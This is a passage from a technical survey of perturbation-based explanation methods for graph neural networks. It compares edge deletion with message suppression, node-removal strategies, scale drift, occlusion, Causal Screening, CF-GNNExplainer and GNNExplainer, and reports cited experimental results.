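This seems to conflict with a theorem in *COMBINEX* (2025), a method that looks for small changes to features and edges that alter a prediction. The theorem is that setting an edge's weight to zero in a layer called GraphConv is equivalent to removing the edge. The proof shows that both operations drop the neighbour's features from the sum, but it does not cover the node's degree, by which the layer, as defined in the paper, divides that sum. The equivalence holds if the network computes the degree from the edge weights, so that a zero weight lowers it. If the degree is fixed before the weight becomes zero, the two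 operations give different results, as in the example with 2, 4 and 9, where they gave 3 and 9.

### Which operation the software performs

The same ambiguity applies to the many explainers that use a soft mask, which assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1. The mask is a gradual form of structural deletion if the explainer applies it before the network computes degrees and attention, and a gradual form of message suppression if it multiplies the finished message.

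Users often don't make this choice themselves, because PyTorch Geometric (PyG), the library with the Captum wrapper, suppresses messages by default. When a layer adds self-edges, as GCN does, PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing* gives them a mask value of 1, so the node's own vector passes through in full. Developers can replace the masking function.

Other explainers change the graph's structure. *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2026) deals with hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. Its explainer can remove a single node from an edge or remove the entire edge. In both cases, it recomputes the degrees so that the normalisation fits the changed graph.

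### Rankings built with one operation and tested with the other

An explainer uses one of these operations to rank edges, and a test of the explainer uses one to score that ranking. The two operations can differ. Di Mauro and colleagues tried all four combinations to find out whether a mismatch matters.

The rankings come from Integrated Gradients, which gives each edge a gate, opens all the gates gradually from 0 to 1, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each gate along the way. The resulting scores sum to the difference between the output with all gates open and with all gates closed. The structural version applies the gate before the network computes its coefficients, while the message version multiplies the finished message by the gate.

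To score a ranking, they removed the top 10% of edges, then the top 20%, and so on up to 50%, and after each removal measured the drop in the logit of the predicted class (its raw score before the softmax). The score is the area under the curve of these drops, so it is high if removing the top-ranked edges lowers the logit a lot. They did this once with structural deletion and once with message suppression.

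The researchers used nine graph-classification datasets. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 40 networks, with ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained each network's predictions on up to 50 test graphs. They excluded the networks for Tox21, a toxicity dataset, because these did little better than guessing. That left eight GCN cases and three GATv2 cases, plus nine GIN cases as controls.

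In theory, the two tests should give the same result on GIN. The largest measured difference was 0.000009, about what rounding errors would produce. This is good evidence that the code carries out the operations correctly.

The next table shows the results for GCN and GATv2. Each number is the score of the ranking built with the same operation as the test, minus the score of the other ranking. A positive number therefore means that the matching ranking did better. The last two columns repeat the comparison with GNNExplainer. The first four datasets are artificial, Reddit-Binary contains online discussions, and the rest contain molecules. (Mutagenicity is the collection of 4,337 molecules that many papers call MUTAG, while MUTAG here is an older set of 188.)

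| Dataset and network | Integrated Gradients, deletion test | Integrated Gradients, suppression test | GNNExplainer, deletion test | GNNExplainer, suppression test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | 1.38 | −0.32 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | −0.14 | −0.71 |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
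| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

With Integrated Gradients, the ranking that matched each test won it in nine of the 11 cases. Ten cases met a weaker criterion, that the two numbers in a row add up to more than zero, and in each of them all ten seeds agreed on the sign. A positive sum means that the structural ranking does better, relative to the message ranking, under structural deletion than under message suppression. Synth-Dist met only the weaker criterion because the message ranking won both tests.

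The exception is BA-2Motifs, where the task is to tell whether a random graph has a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle attached. The sum was −0.26 on average, with a confidence interval that includes zero, but it depended strongly on depth. It was +0.43 for two-layer networks and −0.92 for four-layer networks.

Unsurprisingly, a ranking does best in the test that resembles how it was made. A benchmark that scores every explainer by structural deletion therefore probably favours explainers that use structural deletion themselves, whether or not they describe the network any better. Di Mauro and colleagues also stress that a larger drop in the output shows only that an explanation is more damaging under that particular operation, not that it is better.

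The evidence is strongest for GCN. All three GATv2 cases involve molecules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of the type of data. The results also depend on which output is measured. With the predicted probability instead of the logit, BA-2Motifs met both criteria and SPMotif no longer met either.

The GNNExplainer results are much less regular. The matching ranking won both tests in only four cases, and it lost both on BA-MultiShapes. One likely reason is that GNNExplainer's rankings are unstable. Restarting it on the same graph often gave a ranking only weakly related to the previous one. The main check used 100 training steps, but in a separate pilot the rankings had not settled after 1,600. Because two runs with the same operation can produce different rankings, it is hard to attribute a difference between rankings to the operation.

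A simpler check avoids part of this problem by keeping each GNNExplainer ranking fixed and scoring it with both operations. The scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 cases, with message suppression scoring higher in five and structural deletion in two. The choice of operation therefore affects GNNExplainer's scores too, but the direction varies, so no one could correct for it in advance.

### One direction or both

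Message passing treats an undirected edge as two directed ones, since u sends a message to v and v sends one to u. An explainer can score the two directions separately, and a test can then remove only one of them. This is strange for a chemical bond, because one atom still receives messages from the other but no longer sends any back.

The main experiment above ranked the two directions separately. Di Mauro and colleagues then repeated it, adding the two directions' scores and removing both at once. The matching ranking now won both tests in all 11 cases, up from nine. On BA-2Motifs, this choice, which few papers would report, changed the sum of the two differences from −0.26 to +0.33, and the new confidence interval was entirely above zero.

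### Choosing between deletion and suppression

The choice between structural deletion and message suppression depends on the question. A chemist who wants to know whether a molecule would still count as toxic without a certain bond needs structural deletion, because removing the bond should affect everything that depends on the bond. A developer who wants to know whether a network uses the information in a cited paper may prefer message suppression, which blocks that information without changing the weights of the other citations.

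Structural deletion and message suppression can both take the network outside its training data. Structural deletion can produce molecules that could not exist. Message suppression keeps the molecule intact but creates internal states that never occur in normal use, such as a GCN node whose coefficients are computed for four messages when only three arrive. With GIN, both operations give the same output, so the experimenter only has to consider whether the altered molecule could exist. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting the operation, the output measured, the class explained, and whether the test removes one direction of an edge or both. If the purpose of the explanation doesn't determine which operation to use, they recommend testing with both.

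### Ways to remove a node

The same problem is harder for nodes, because a node has features, edges and, in graph classification, a place in the final sum or average. The four common ways to remove a node each affect the network's computation differently.

| Operation | Node's features | Edges and degrees | Messages pass through the node | Node counts in the final sum or average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
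| Drop the node | gone | change | no | no |
| Isolate it by cutting its edges | kept | change | no | yes |
| Set its features to zero | zero | unchanged | yes | yes |
| Set its features to the average | average | unchanged | yes | yes |

Removing a node is the most thorough option and has the most side effects. It also removes all the node's edges, which changes the degrees of its neighbours and, in networks with GCN-style normalisation, the coefficients on their other edges. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) describes this effect and estimates how removing a node from the training data would change the trained network. In attribution, the network's weights stay fixed, but the coefficients change in the same way.

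*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021), which estimates Shapley values for nodes and features, isolates a node to exclude it and argues that this "totally removes" the node's effect on the prediction. That is roughly right when the prediction concerns another node, although in a GCN the neighbours' coefficients still shift. It is wrong for graph classification, because the isolated node's own features still enter the final sum or average.

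Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, measured how much can leak this way. They kept only a few of the top-ranked edges in each training graph, trained a new GCN on the result, and tested it on complete graphs. Dropping the isolated nodes cut accuracy from 65% to 17% on the 188 molecules of MUTAG and from 85% to 65% on a set of enzymes. The higher accuracy had come largely from those nodes rather than the edges under test. On datasets without node features, keeping the isolated nodes made no noticeable difference.

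The 17% accuracy should be treated with some caution. MUTAG has two classes, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. A network that scores 17% is systematically wrong, possibly because it was trained on tiny graphs and tested on complete ones. The test set is also small. Still, the enzyme result supports the same conclusion, and Rezaei and colleagues recommend dropping every node that loses all its edges.

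In node classification, isolating nodes also cuts paths. If the prediction concerns v and the experimenter keeps only a node w three steps away, w will always appear to have no effect. Duval and Malliaros therefore put one shortest path from w to v back into the graph and give the nodes along it average features, so w's information can reach v. However, the resulting graph mixes two kinds of removal, isolation and feature averaging.

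Replacing a node's features leaves the edges in place, so no paths are broken. SubgraphX searches for an important connected group of nodes, and its implementation in DIG, a library of graph methods, sets features to zero by default. PGM-Explainer, which fits a probabilistic model to the results of many perturbations, instead uses each feature's average over all nodes. An average is usually less extreme than zero, but for atom types it can describe an atom that is part carbon and part nitrogen.

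Neither replacement hides the node completely. In a chain a–b–c, setting b's features to zero removes b's own contribution to c in the first layer. But b still receives a message from a, so its new vector is generally not zero, and b sends that vector to c in the second layer. The network can also still detect that b exists, because the node degrees have not changed.

Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, tested how much information gets past a zero mask. They collected pairs of molecules that share a fragment and differ elsewhere, and for each fragment chose the pair whose solubility predictions from a GIN differed most. Then they masked everything outside the shared fragment. A perfect mask would give the network the same information about both molecules, so its two predictions would be identical.

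They compared zeroing features with replacing the masked atoms with chemically plausible fragments and averaging the prediction over several of them. The table shows the remaining difference between the two predictions, separately for masked parts attached to the shared fragment at one point and at several.

| Masking | One attachment point | Several points | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.81 | 2.52 | 2.91 |
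| Features set to zero | 2.08 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Plausible fragments from a database | 1.68 | 1.32 | 1.72 |
| Share of pairs with a valid replacement | 88% | 53% | 65% |

Setting features to zero removed only between a quarter and two fifths of the difference. These pairs were chosen because their predictions were far apart, so the remaining difference will usually be smaller in absolute terms for other pairs. Even so, an explainer that zeroes out atoms often measures the effect of hiding what the atoms are while leaving their arrangement visible to the network.

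The replacements did better, but by less than one might hope, and they failed for up to half of the pairs. Their results also cover only the pairs for which a replacement existed, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Replacing a part shows how it compares with typical alternatives rather than what happens without it. That comparison is often what a chemist wants to know, but the method needs a source of realistic alternatives. Chemistry has large databases of molecules, whereas it's unclear what a typical replacement for part of a social network would be.

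### Scale drift

A soft mask value of 0.5 halves a message, which weakens the information in it but also makes its numbers smaller. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *NICE* that an explainer can't separate these two effects. The prediction may fall because the network lost information it needed, or because its later layers receive smaller numbers than they did in training.

They define the message scale S of a layer as the average squared length of its messages. Let ρₑ be the mask value of edge e, and let ηₑ be the share of the layer's total squared length that comes from that edge. Masking then changes the scale by

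S(masked) / S(original) ≤ 1 − Σₑ (1 − ρₑ²) ηₑ

If edges that carry half of the total have a mask value of 0.5, for example, the scale falls to 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 of its original value. Luo and colleagues call the growing mismatch over several layers scale drift. If one edge has the mask value ρ everywhere and always carries at least a share η of the total, the ratios for L layers multiply to at most

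[ 1 − (1 − ρ²) η ]ᴸ

With the same numbers and three layers, that is 0.625³, or about 0.24.

The proof of the bound treats each layer separately and assumes that the vectors entering it are the same as without the mask. When the masked network runs, the vectors entering the second layer have already changed, and a bias term or a normalisation step could enlarge them again. The proof therefore shows that masking shrinks messages within each layer, but not that the shrinkage accumulates across layers.

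The evidence for accumulation comes from measurements by Luo and colleagues. They took molecules with a known correct explanation, such as a benzene ring, kept the messages on the edges in that explanation, and masked all the others. In both GCN and GIN, message scale was below normal from the first layer on, and the gap persisted or widened in later layers. Because the kept edges were the correct ones, a poor choice of edges could not have caused the drop.

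The mask may not have caused the drift. Luo and colleagues explain only GINs in their main tests, and Di Mauro and colleagues prove that setting messages to zero in a standard GIN is exactly equivalent to deleting the edges. Deletion would therefore have produced the same drift. In these networks, smaller aggregates are part of having fewer neighbours. Whether they count as a distortion depends on whether the explanation is supposed to cover the number of neighbours or only the content of their messages.

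### Noise of equal length

Luo and colleagues propose to corrupt messages without shrinking them. For a message m, they draw a random vector ε of the same length, pointing in any direction with equal probability, and replace m with

√ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε

The message is intact when ρ is 1 and pure noise when ρ is 0. Its squared length stays the same on average, because m contributes a share ρ, ε contributes 1 − ρ, and the cross term averages to zero. With ρ = 0.25, ordinary masking would shrink the message to a quarter of its length, whereas this mixture scales the original message by half and adds enough noise to preserve the average squared length.

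Their explainer, NICE, uses these mixtures in two steps. It first learns a value of ρ for each edge so that the network keeps its original prediction under many random draws. One penalty discourages predictions that vary between draws, and another discourages restoring too many edges. NICE then moves gradually from pure noise towards the learned values and scores each edge by how much restoring it helps the prediction along the way. On the benzene task, removing the penalty for variation raised the average loss in the prediction from 0.23 to 0.37. Removing the penalty for restoring too many edges raised the average ρ from 0.27 to 0.84, so the explainer restored most of the molecule.

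Luo and colleagues compared noise with masking by applying both to the same edges, once with the known explanation left intact and once with an equal number of random edges left intact. They measured how far the vector representing the whole graph moved, relative to its length, and how much the log-probability of the original class fell. Each cell gives the masking result first and the noise result second, and lower is better.

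| Dataset | Shift of the graph's vector, known explanation | Loss in prediction, known explanation | Loss in prediction, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | 0.31 / 0.07 | 0.57 / 0.02 | 0.59 / 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | 0.45 / 0.16 | 0.36 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.13 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.29 / 0.44 |
| Benzene | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.43 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.42 / 0.53 |
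| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.11 / 0.19 |

The main text of the paper reports only the first two datasets, where noise cuts the loss in prediction by 79% on average. In the other four, which are in an appendix, noise usually keeps the graph's vector somewhat closer to the original, but the prediction suffers more in six of the eight comparisons. Many of these differences are small compared with the spread between molecules, so noise appears to have no consistent advantage for predictions on these datasets.

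The number of corrupted edges may explain the contrast. In Rings-Count and Rings-Max, the known explanation covers 61% and 46% of the edges on average, so about half the messages stay clean. In the other four, it covers between 1% and 13%, so nearly all messages turn into noise. This is a problem for the method because an explainer is usually meant to find a small part of the graph.

In the first layer of a typical GIN, a message is the neighbour's feature vector, and a random vector of the same length doesn't describe any atom in the training data. The noise can also change the scale of the summed messages, which the next step of the network uses. If four neighbours send identical messages of length 1, their sum has length 4, but four random vectors of length 1 partly cancel, so their sum has length about 2.

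Finally, noise can't replace deletion when the question is about the edge itself. With noise, the edge stays in the graph and a message of the usual size still arrives, so NICE measures how much the content of the messages matters. Luo and colleagues say they do not regard adding noise as a smoother form of edge deletion. A chemist who wants to know what happens without the bond still has to delete it, even though the network may never have seen a molecule like the one that remains.

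## Deleting one edge or node at a time

Deleting one bond from a molecule and running the network again measures the effect of that bond. Doing this for every bond in turn gives a full attribution, and it is the closest graph equivalent of sliding a grey square across a photograph:

1. Find the computation graph of the prediction, run the network on it and record the output f(G).
2. Delete one edge e and run the network on what remains, G∖e.
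3. Give e the score f(G) − f(G∖e).
4. Put the edge back and repeat with the next one.

He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, use this formula and keep the name "occlusion". The score is positive if the edge raised the output and negative if it lowered the output. The same loop works for nodes, and for events in graphs whose edges have timestamps.

*From Priors to Predictions* (2025) applies a variant to a GNN that predicts a colour for every node. Each edge's score is the mean squared difference between the outputs with and without that edge, averaged over ten runs. The scores are then rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Squaring hides whether an edge supported or opposed the output, and rescaling gives the top edge a score of 1 even if no edge matters much.

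The loop runs the network once for each edge, plus once for the intact graph, so denser graphs need more runs. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) uses three-layer GCNs on three artificial datasets, whose average computation graphs have 19, 34 and 1,106 edges. When Kasanishi and colleagues timed the method, it took 3.6 seconds on Cora and 120 seconds on the co-author network. But the runs are independent, so a computer can do many of them in parallel.

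### Which output to record

The experimenter has to decide whether f is the predicted class's logit or its probability. Suppose a network with two classes gives them logits of 5 and 1, and deleting an edge lowers both by 2. The logit of the predicted class has dropped a lot, but its probability is still 0.98, because it depends only on the gap between the logits. However, probabilities barely change when the network is very confident. Shrinking the gap from 8 to 6 lowers the probability by 0.002, while an equally large change from 1 to −1 lowers it by 0.46.

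Di Mauro and colleagues also measure a margin, which for two classes is just this gap. For more classes it is

margin = z_c − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where z_c is the logit of the class in question and the sum runs over all the other classes. The margin avoids both problems, but it's not a neutral choice either, since the three outputs can disagree about the same deletions. In one of their tests on BA-2Motifs, suppressing messages lowered the logit more than structural deletion did, but lowered the probability less.

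The probabilities compared before and after a deletion also have to be for the same class. Suppose the network gives class A a probability of 0.55, and deleting an edge lowers this to 0.45, so class B now leads with 0.55. An experimenter who records only the top class's probability sees 0.55 both times and concludes that the edge has no effect, although deleting it changed the prediction.

The class the network originally predicted is the natural choice for measuring the change in score after a deletion if the goal is to explain what the network did. The true class is more useful for finding which edges caused a mistake. *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021) defines an edge's contribution as the increase in the model's error when that edge is deleted.

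### Two edges and a triangle

Deleting one edge or node at a time can give misleading results even when every run is perfectly accurate. For example, one simple network might output 1 if at least one of two edges is present, and another might output 1 only if all three edges of a triangle are present, with both outputting 0 otherwise.

| | Either of two edges | All three triangle edges |
|---|---|---|
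| Output with all edges | 1 | 1 |
| Output after deleting any one edge | 1 | 0 |
| Score of each edge | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the scores | 0 | 3 |
| Output with no edges | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect of the edges | 1 | 1 |

Deleting one edge at a time gives both edges a score of 0, even though together they determine the output. It also overcounts the effect of the triangle's edges, whose scores add up to 3 when their total effect is 1.

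A little algebra shows where the errors come from. Let a, b and c be 1 if the edge is present and 0 if not. The outputs are then

either of two: a + b − ab

triangle: abc

Deleting edge a removes every term that contains a. In the two-edge network this removes a and −ab, which cancel. In the triangle it removes abc, but so does deleting b or c, so the same term counts three times. In general, single deletion counts a term once for each edge in it, and the scores add up properly only if every term contains a single edge or the errors happen to cancel. (Shapley values would split the total of 1 evenly in both cases, at a higher cost.)

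The error in the two-edge case is more harmful because the decisive edges get the same scores as irrelevant ones. In the triangle, the scores are wrong but the ranking is right, because all three edges still score higher than any irrelevant edge.

### Why message passing produces both patterns

A network with more than one layer always has terms that involve several edges. A message from a node two steps away must cross two edges, and deleting either one stops it. He and Mishne write the output of a GNN without non-linear functions as a sum over paths, where each path contributes a product of the steps along it. Even in this simple network, an edge's effect therefore depends on the other edges on the same path.

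Redundancy often comes from neighbours that resemble each other. If three neighbours all send the message 4 and the node takes the mean, deleting any one edge leaves the mean at 4, so every edge scores 0. This is likely to be common in citation networks, where papers tend to cite others on the same subject. Cycles can also create redundancy. *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* points out that a direct neighbour can also be a neighbour at two steps, so its information may still arrive after its own edge is deleted. The paper therefore chooses edges using rules that depend on the data as well as the scores, such as requiring the chosen edges in a molecule to be connected.

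The most common non-linear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. He and Mishne note that deleting an edge can switch ReLU units on or off unpredictably. In GCN and GAT, deletion also changes the weights of the remaining messages.

When every edge scores low, the edges may be redundant, or the network may hardly use them at all. *GInX-Eval* (2023) reports that on some datasets, a GIN still performed well after fine-tuning on graphs with the supposedly important edges removed. The suggested reason is that node and edge features matter more than graph structure in those datasets.

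One extra run, with all the edges deleted at once, helps to tell these cases apart. If the output barely changes, the edges probably don't matter much. If it changes far more than the sum of the single-edge scores, some edges are redundant, and if it changes far less, some edges probably depend on each other. The check isn't conclusive, because the errors from redundancy and dependence can cancel out.

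### Adding edges in sequence: Causal Screening

Causal Screening tries to account for these dependencies by scoring each edge together with the edges already chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, describe it as a greedy search. It starts with no edges, tries adding each available edge, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats until it has K edges. The score of edge e, given the set S of edges chosen so far, is

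p(G) · log[ p(S + e) / p(S) ]

where p is the probability of the originally predicted class when the network receives the graph in brackets. Within one step, p(G) and p(S) are the same for every candidate, so the search simply picks the edge that gives the highest probability.

Their example is a molecule that a GIN classifies as mutagenic. Given only one nitrogen–oxygen bond, the network assigns this class a probability of 0.72, and adding a second such bond raises it to 0.95. Both bonds belong to the mutation-causing nitro group, NO₂. A nitrogen–carbon bond that a gradient method ranked first gives only 0.31 alone, and 0.35 with a carbon–carbon bond added.

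For a graph with n edges, the search takes n runs to choose the first edge, n − 1 for the second, and so on. Choosing 4 of the 31 edges in a typical molecule takes 118 runs. Choosing 60 of the 595 edges in an average graph from REDDIT-MULTI-5K, a collection of online discussions, takes 33,930 runs. *GISExplainer* (2024) reduces the number of candidates by considering only edges that touch the current subgraph.

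Wang and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning on many graphs to train a second network, RC-Explainer, to choose the edges. The reward for each added edge is the score above, plus 1 if the subgraph now gets the original prediction or minus 1 if it doesn't. The next table shows how often 10% of the edges were enough to recover the prediction. Of the methods they compared it with, CXPlain is the closest to single deletion, because it learns to estimate the effect of hiding a single part. Visual Genome consists of photographs that annotators turned into graphs of objects and relations, such as "surfboard on water".

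| Dataset | RC-Explainer | CXPlain | Best other method | Seconds per graph, RC-Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 23.8 |
| Visual Genome | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.3 |

These gaps are large, but the test favours RC-Explainer because its reward includes a bonus for exactly what the test measures. The comparison also leaves out the greedy search and plain single deletion, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from adding edges in sequence.

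Small subgraphs also differ from the graphs the network was trained on. In one Visual Genome example, RC-Explainer first selected the edge "surfboard on water", which nearly restored the prediction "surfing". It then added "footprint on sand", which is not connected to the first edge, and the prediction got worse. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to distribution shift.

On the two-edge network, the greedy search includes only one of the two equally good edges in its explanation, because the first edge it tries raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other then adds nothing. On the triangle, no single edge or pair of edges raises the output, so the search has no basis for choosing its first two edges. In a larger graph, it could easily fill its explanation with irrelevant ones.

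Starting from the whole graph and repeatedly deleting the edge that matters least would avoid this problem, because it would remove the irrelevant edges and leave the triangle intact. It would still keep only one of the two redundant edges, and it would take about 175,000 runs on the REDDIT graph instead of 34,000.

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* raises a more general objection to any search for a small set of edges that preserves a prediction. It warns of "hindsight bias" when the search runs separately for each example. If a network predicts the majority class among ten neighbours, one neighbour of that class may be enough to reproduce the prediction. The search then keeps only that neighbour's edge, even though the network used all ten.

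### The smallest set of deletions that changes the class

CF-GNNExplainer looks for a counterfactual explanation of a node's predicted class that uses as few deletions as possible. Unlike Causal Screening, it doesn't need the user to say how many edges to return. Lucic and colleagues minimise

L = [class unchanged] · log p(G′) + β · (number of deleted edges)

Here G′ is the graph after the deletions, p is again the probability of the original class, and the bracket is 1 until the class changes and 0 afterwards. At first, minimizing the loss lowers the probability of the original class. Once the class has changed, only the penalty for deletions remains, and minimizing it restores deleted edges. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

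Trying every set of edges would take too long on a large graph, so the method follows gradients:

1. Give every edge a number, initially 1.
2. Apply a sigmoid, which maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and delete the edges whose value is below 0.5.
3. Run the original network on the remaining graph. If the class has changed, save the set of deletions if it is the smallest so far.
4. Adjust the numbers along the gradient of the loss and return to step 2. Lucic and colleagues used 500 rounds.

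The method was tested on artificial graphs in which the network has to recognise nodes that belong to an attached pattern. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are trees with six-node cycles or 3 by 3 grids attached, and BA-Shapes is a graph with house-shaped patterns attached. An explanation counts as correct if it deletes only edges inside the pattern.

| | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
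| **CF-GNNExplainer** | | | |
| Nodes for which it found no change of class | 21% | 7% | 39% |
| Average number of deletions | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Correct explanations | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| **Random deletions** | | | |
| Nodes for which they found no change of class | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average number of deletions | 4.7 | 9.1 | 503 |
| Correct explanations | 63% | 77% | 17% |

The explanations are short, and the edges they delete are nearly always in the right place, but the standard is lenient because deleting one edge of a six-edge cycle counts as correct. More worryingly, CF-GNNExplainer found no explanation for up to 39% of nodes, even though random deletions changed the class of every node, which shows that an explanation always existed.

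On Tree-Grid, the average of 1.5 edges also implies that at least about half of the successful explanations are a single edge. Deleting edges one at a time would have found those too, with about 35 runs instead of 500 rounds.

On the two-edge network, the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes the output contains both edges, which is the correct explanation. On the triangle, the smallest set is any one edge, so the explanation leaves out two edges that matter just as much. *ATEX-CF* (2026) argues that the minimal set is unique if each further change has less effect. The triangle is a counterexample, because the first deletion has the full effect and later ones have none, yet there are three minimal sets.

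Deleting more edges doesn't always make the predicted class more likely to change, either. Lucic and colleagues also tried deleting all of a node's edges. On the two tree datasets, this never changed the predicted class of a node in a pattern, although CF-GNNExplainer usually changed it by deleting one or two well-chosen edges.

In *RACE*, Yao and Zhao (2026) found the same effect in graphs with several types of edge, such as co-authorship and citation. Their method deletes all edges of one or more types at a time. With ten types or fewer, it can try every combination, which takes about ten seconds for ten types. It therefore either finds the smallest combination whose deletion changes the predicted class or establishes that none does. Some predictions changed when only some types were deleted but not when all of them were.

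Some combination of edge deletions changed the prediction for only 17% to 33% of the nodes, depending on the dataset. For the other nodes, even deleting every edge left the prediction unchanged. This may be because a node's own features reach its next vector in Yao and Zhao's network by a separate route that deletion doesn't affect. It is useful to know that no such explanation exists for these nodes, but a gradient search can't establish this, because it can fail to find an explanation that does exist.

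When deleting some combination of edges does change the class, the method narrows that combination by restoring the deleted edges one at a time. It keeps each restoration if the class stays changed, and stops when a full pass restores nothing more. Restoring any one of the remaining edges would then undo the change, but a smaller set of deletions that changes the class may still exist.

CF-GNNExplainer handles only deletions and only node classification. De Sanctis and colleagues extend the approach to whole graphs, added edges and changes in node features. They report up to 56.3% higher validity (how often the class changes) than earlier methods. Villia and colleagues restrict deletions to a subgraph that SubgraphX has marked as important. These deletions only have to weaken the original prediction, because added edges can then change the class.

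A deletion can also change the class by exploiting a weakness in the network rather than by removing the evidence it normally uses. Attackers look for similar small changes. Lucic and colleagues cite their accuracy scores to argue that their explanations differ from such attacks, but those scores can only be computed when the correct explanation is known. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes another approach, RCExplainer (unrelated to RC-Explainer), which models the network's decision regions to find deletions that change the class robustly.

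### When single deletion is enough

Sometimes we only want to know the effect of a single deletion, as when a chemist asks about one particular bond. One extra run of the model is enough to find out, and redundancy elsewhere in the graph doesn't make the answer wrong.

Single deletion also gives correct amounts when the effects of edges add up. They add up exactly in a one-layer GNN that sums its messages and has no non-linear function, because each edge then contributes only its own message. For deeper linear networks, He and Mishne prove that deleting any number of edges within one layer changes the output by the sum of their scores. This doesn't hold for deleting an edge from the input graph, which removes it from every layer at once.

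If only the ranking matters, single deletion can also work when the prediction depends on several edges or nodes jointly. This probably explains why it did well on benzene rings in the comparison by Kasanishi and colleagues. But the molecules in that comparison have at most nine atoms besides hydrogen, too few for two benzene rings. In a larger molecule with two separate rings, either ring alone would make the molecule aromatic, so every bond could score close to zero.

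An experimenter who suspects this can delete edges in pairs and compute

f(G) − f(G∖a) − f(G∖b) + f(G∖{a, b})

The result is −1 for the two redundant edges, +1 for any two edges of the triangle, and 0 when the effects of a and b add up. With 31 edges there are 465 pairs, which is manageable, but an average computation graph in BA-Shapes has about 611,000 pairs. Testing pairs can also miss larger groups. If any one of three edges is enough for the prediction, deleting two of them changes nothing. Deleting a pair of bonds would reveal the effect of the two benzene rings only if the pair included a bond from each.

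## Learning a mask over all edges at once

Testing edges one at a time, in pairs or in sequence either misses groups of edges that work together or takes many runs. GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, instead learns a soft mask by adjusting the strengths of all the edges together until the network can make its original prediction from as few edges as possible. It therefore looks for edges that are sufficient for the prediction rather than necessary to it.

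### From the best subgraph to a mask

Ying and colleagues start from the idea that the best explanation is the small subgraph that carries the most information about the prediction. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the classes. Entropy is 0 when the network is certain and 1 when it considers two classes equally likely. For a subgraph G_S, the quantity to maximise is

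MI = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

The trained network is fixed, so H(Y) is a constant. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the other term, the conditional entropy, which is the network's uncertainty when it receives only the subgraph.

Taken literally, this target can favour a subgraph that reverses the prediction, because low entropy means that the network is confident in some class, not necessarily the original one. With two classes, a subgraph that gives the original class a probability of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while one that gives it a probability of 0.01 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the second would be chosen. The version that Ying and colleagues run avoids this by minimising −log p(c), where c is the predicted class.

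The search is also far too large, since a molecule with 31 edges has about 2.1 billion subgraphs. Ying and colleagues therefore replace the choice of a subgraph with a probability ωₑ for each edge e. Every edge is present or absent independently of the others, and the aim becomes a low average entropy over the subgraphs that result. Computing that average would still take many runs, so they run the network just once, on the average graph, in which edge e has strength ωₑ:

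average of H(Y | G_S) → H(Y | average of G_S)

The derivation assumes convexity to make this swap. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its curve never runs below the curve. For a convex function, Jensen's inequality makes the new target a lower bound on the old one, not an upper bound as Ying and colleagues write. The new target can therefore be small while the old one is large.

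Suppose the loss for an edge of strength ω is |2ω − 1|, which is convex. The loss is 1 both with the edge (ω = 1) and without it (ω = 0), so if the edge is present half the time, the average loss is 1. On the average graph, where the edge has strength 0.5, the loss is 0. An explainer that minimises the loss on the average graph will set the strength to 0.5, although the network does badly on both of the graphs that could exist.

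Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks aren't convex, but they report that the optimisation still tends to produce good explanations. Without convexity, the derivation doesn't guarantee much, so the case for the method rests on how well it works.

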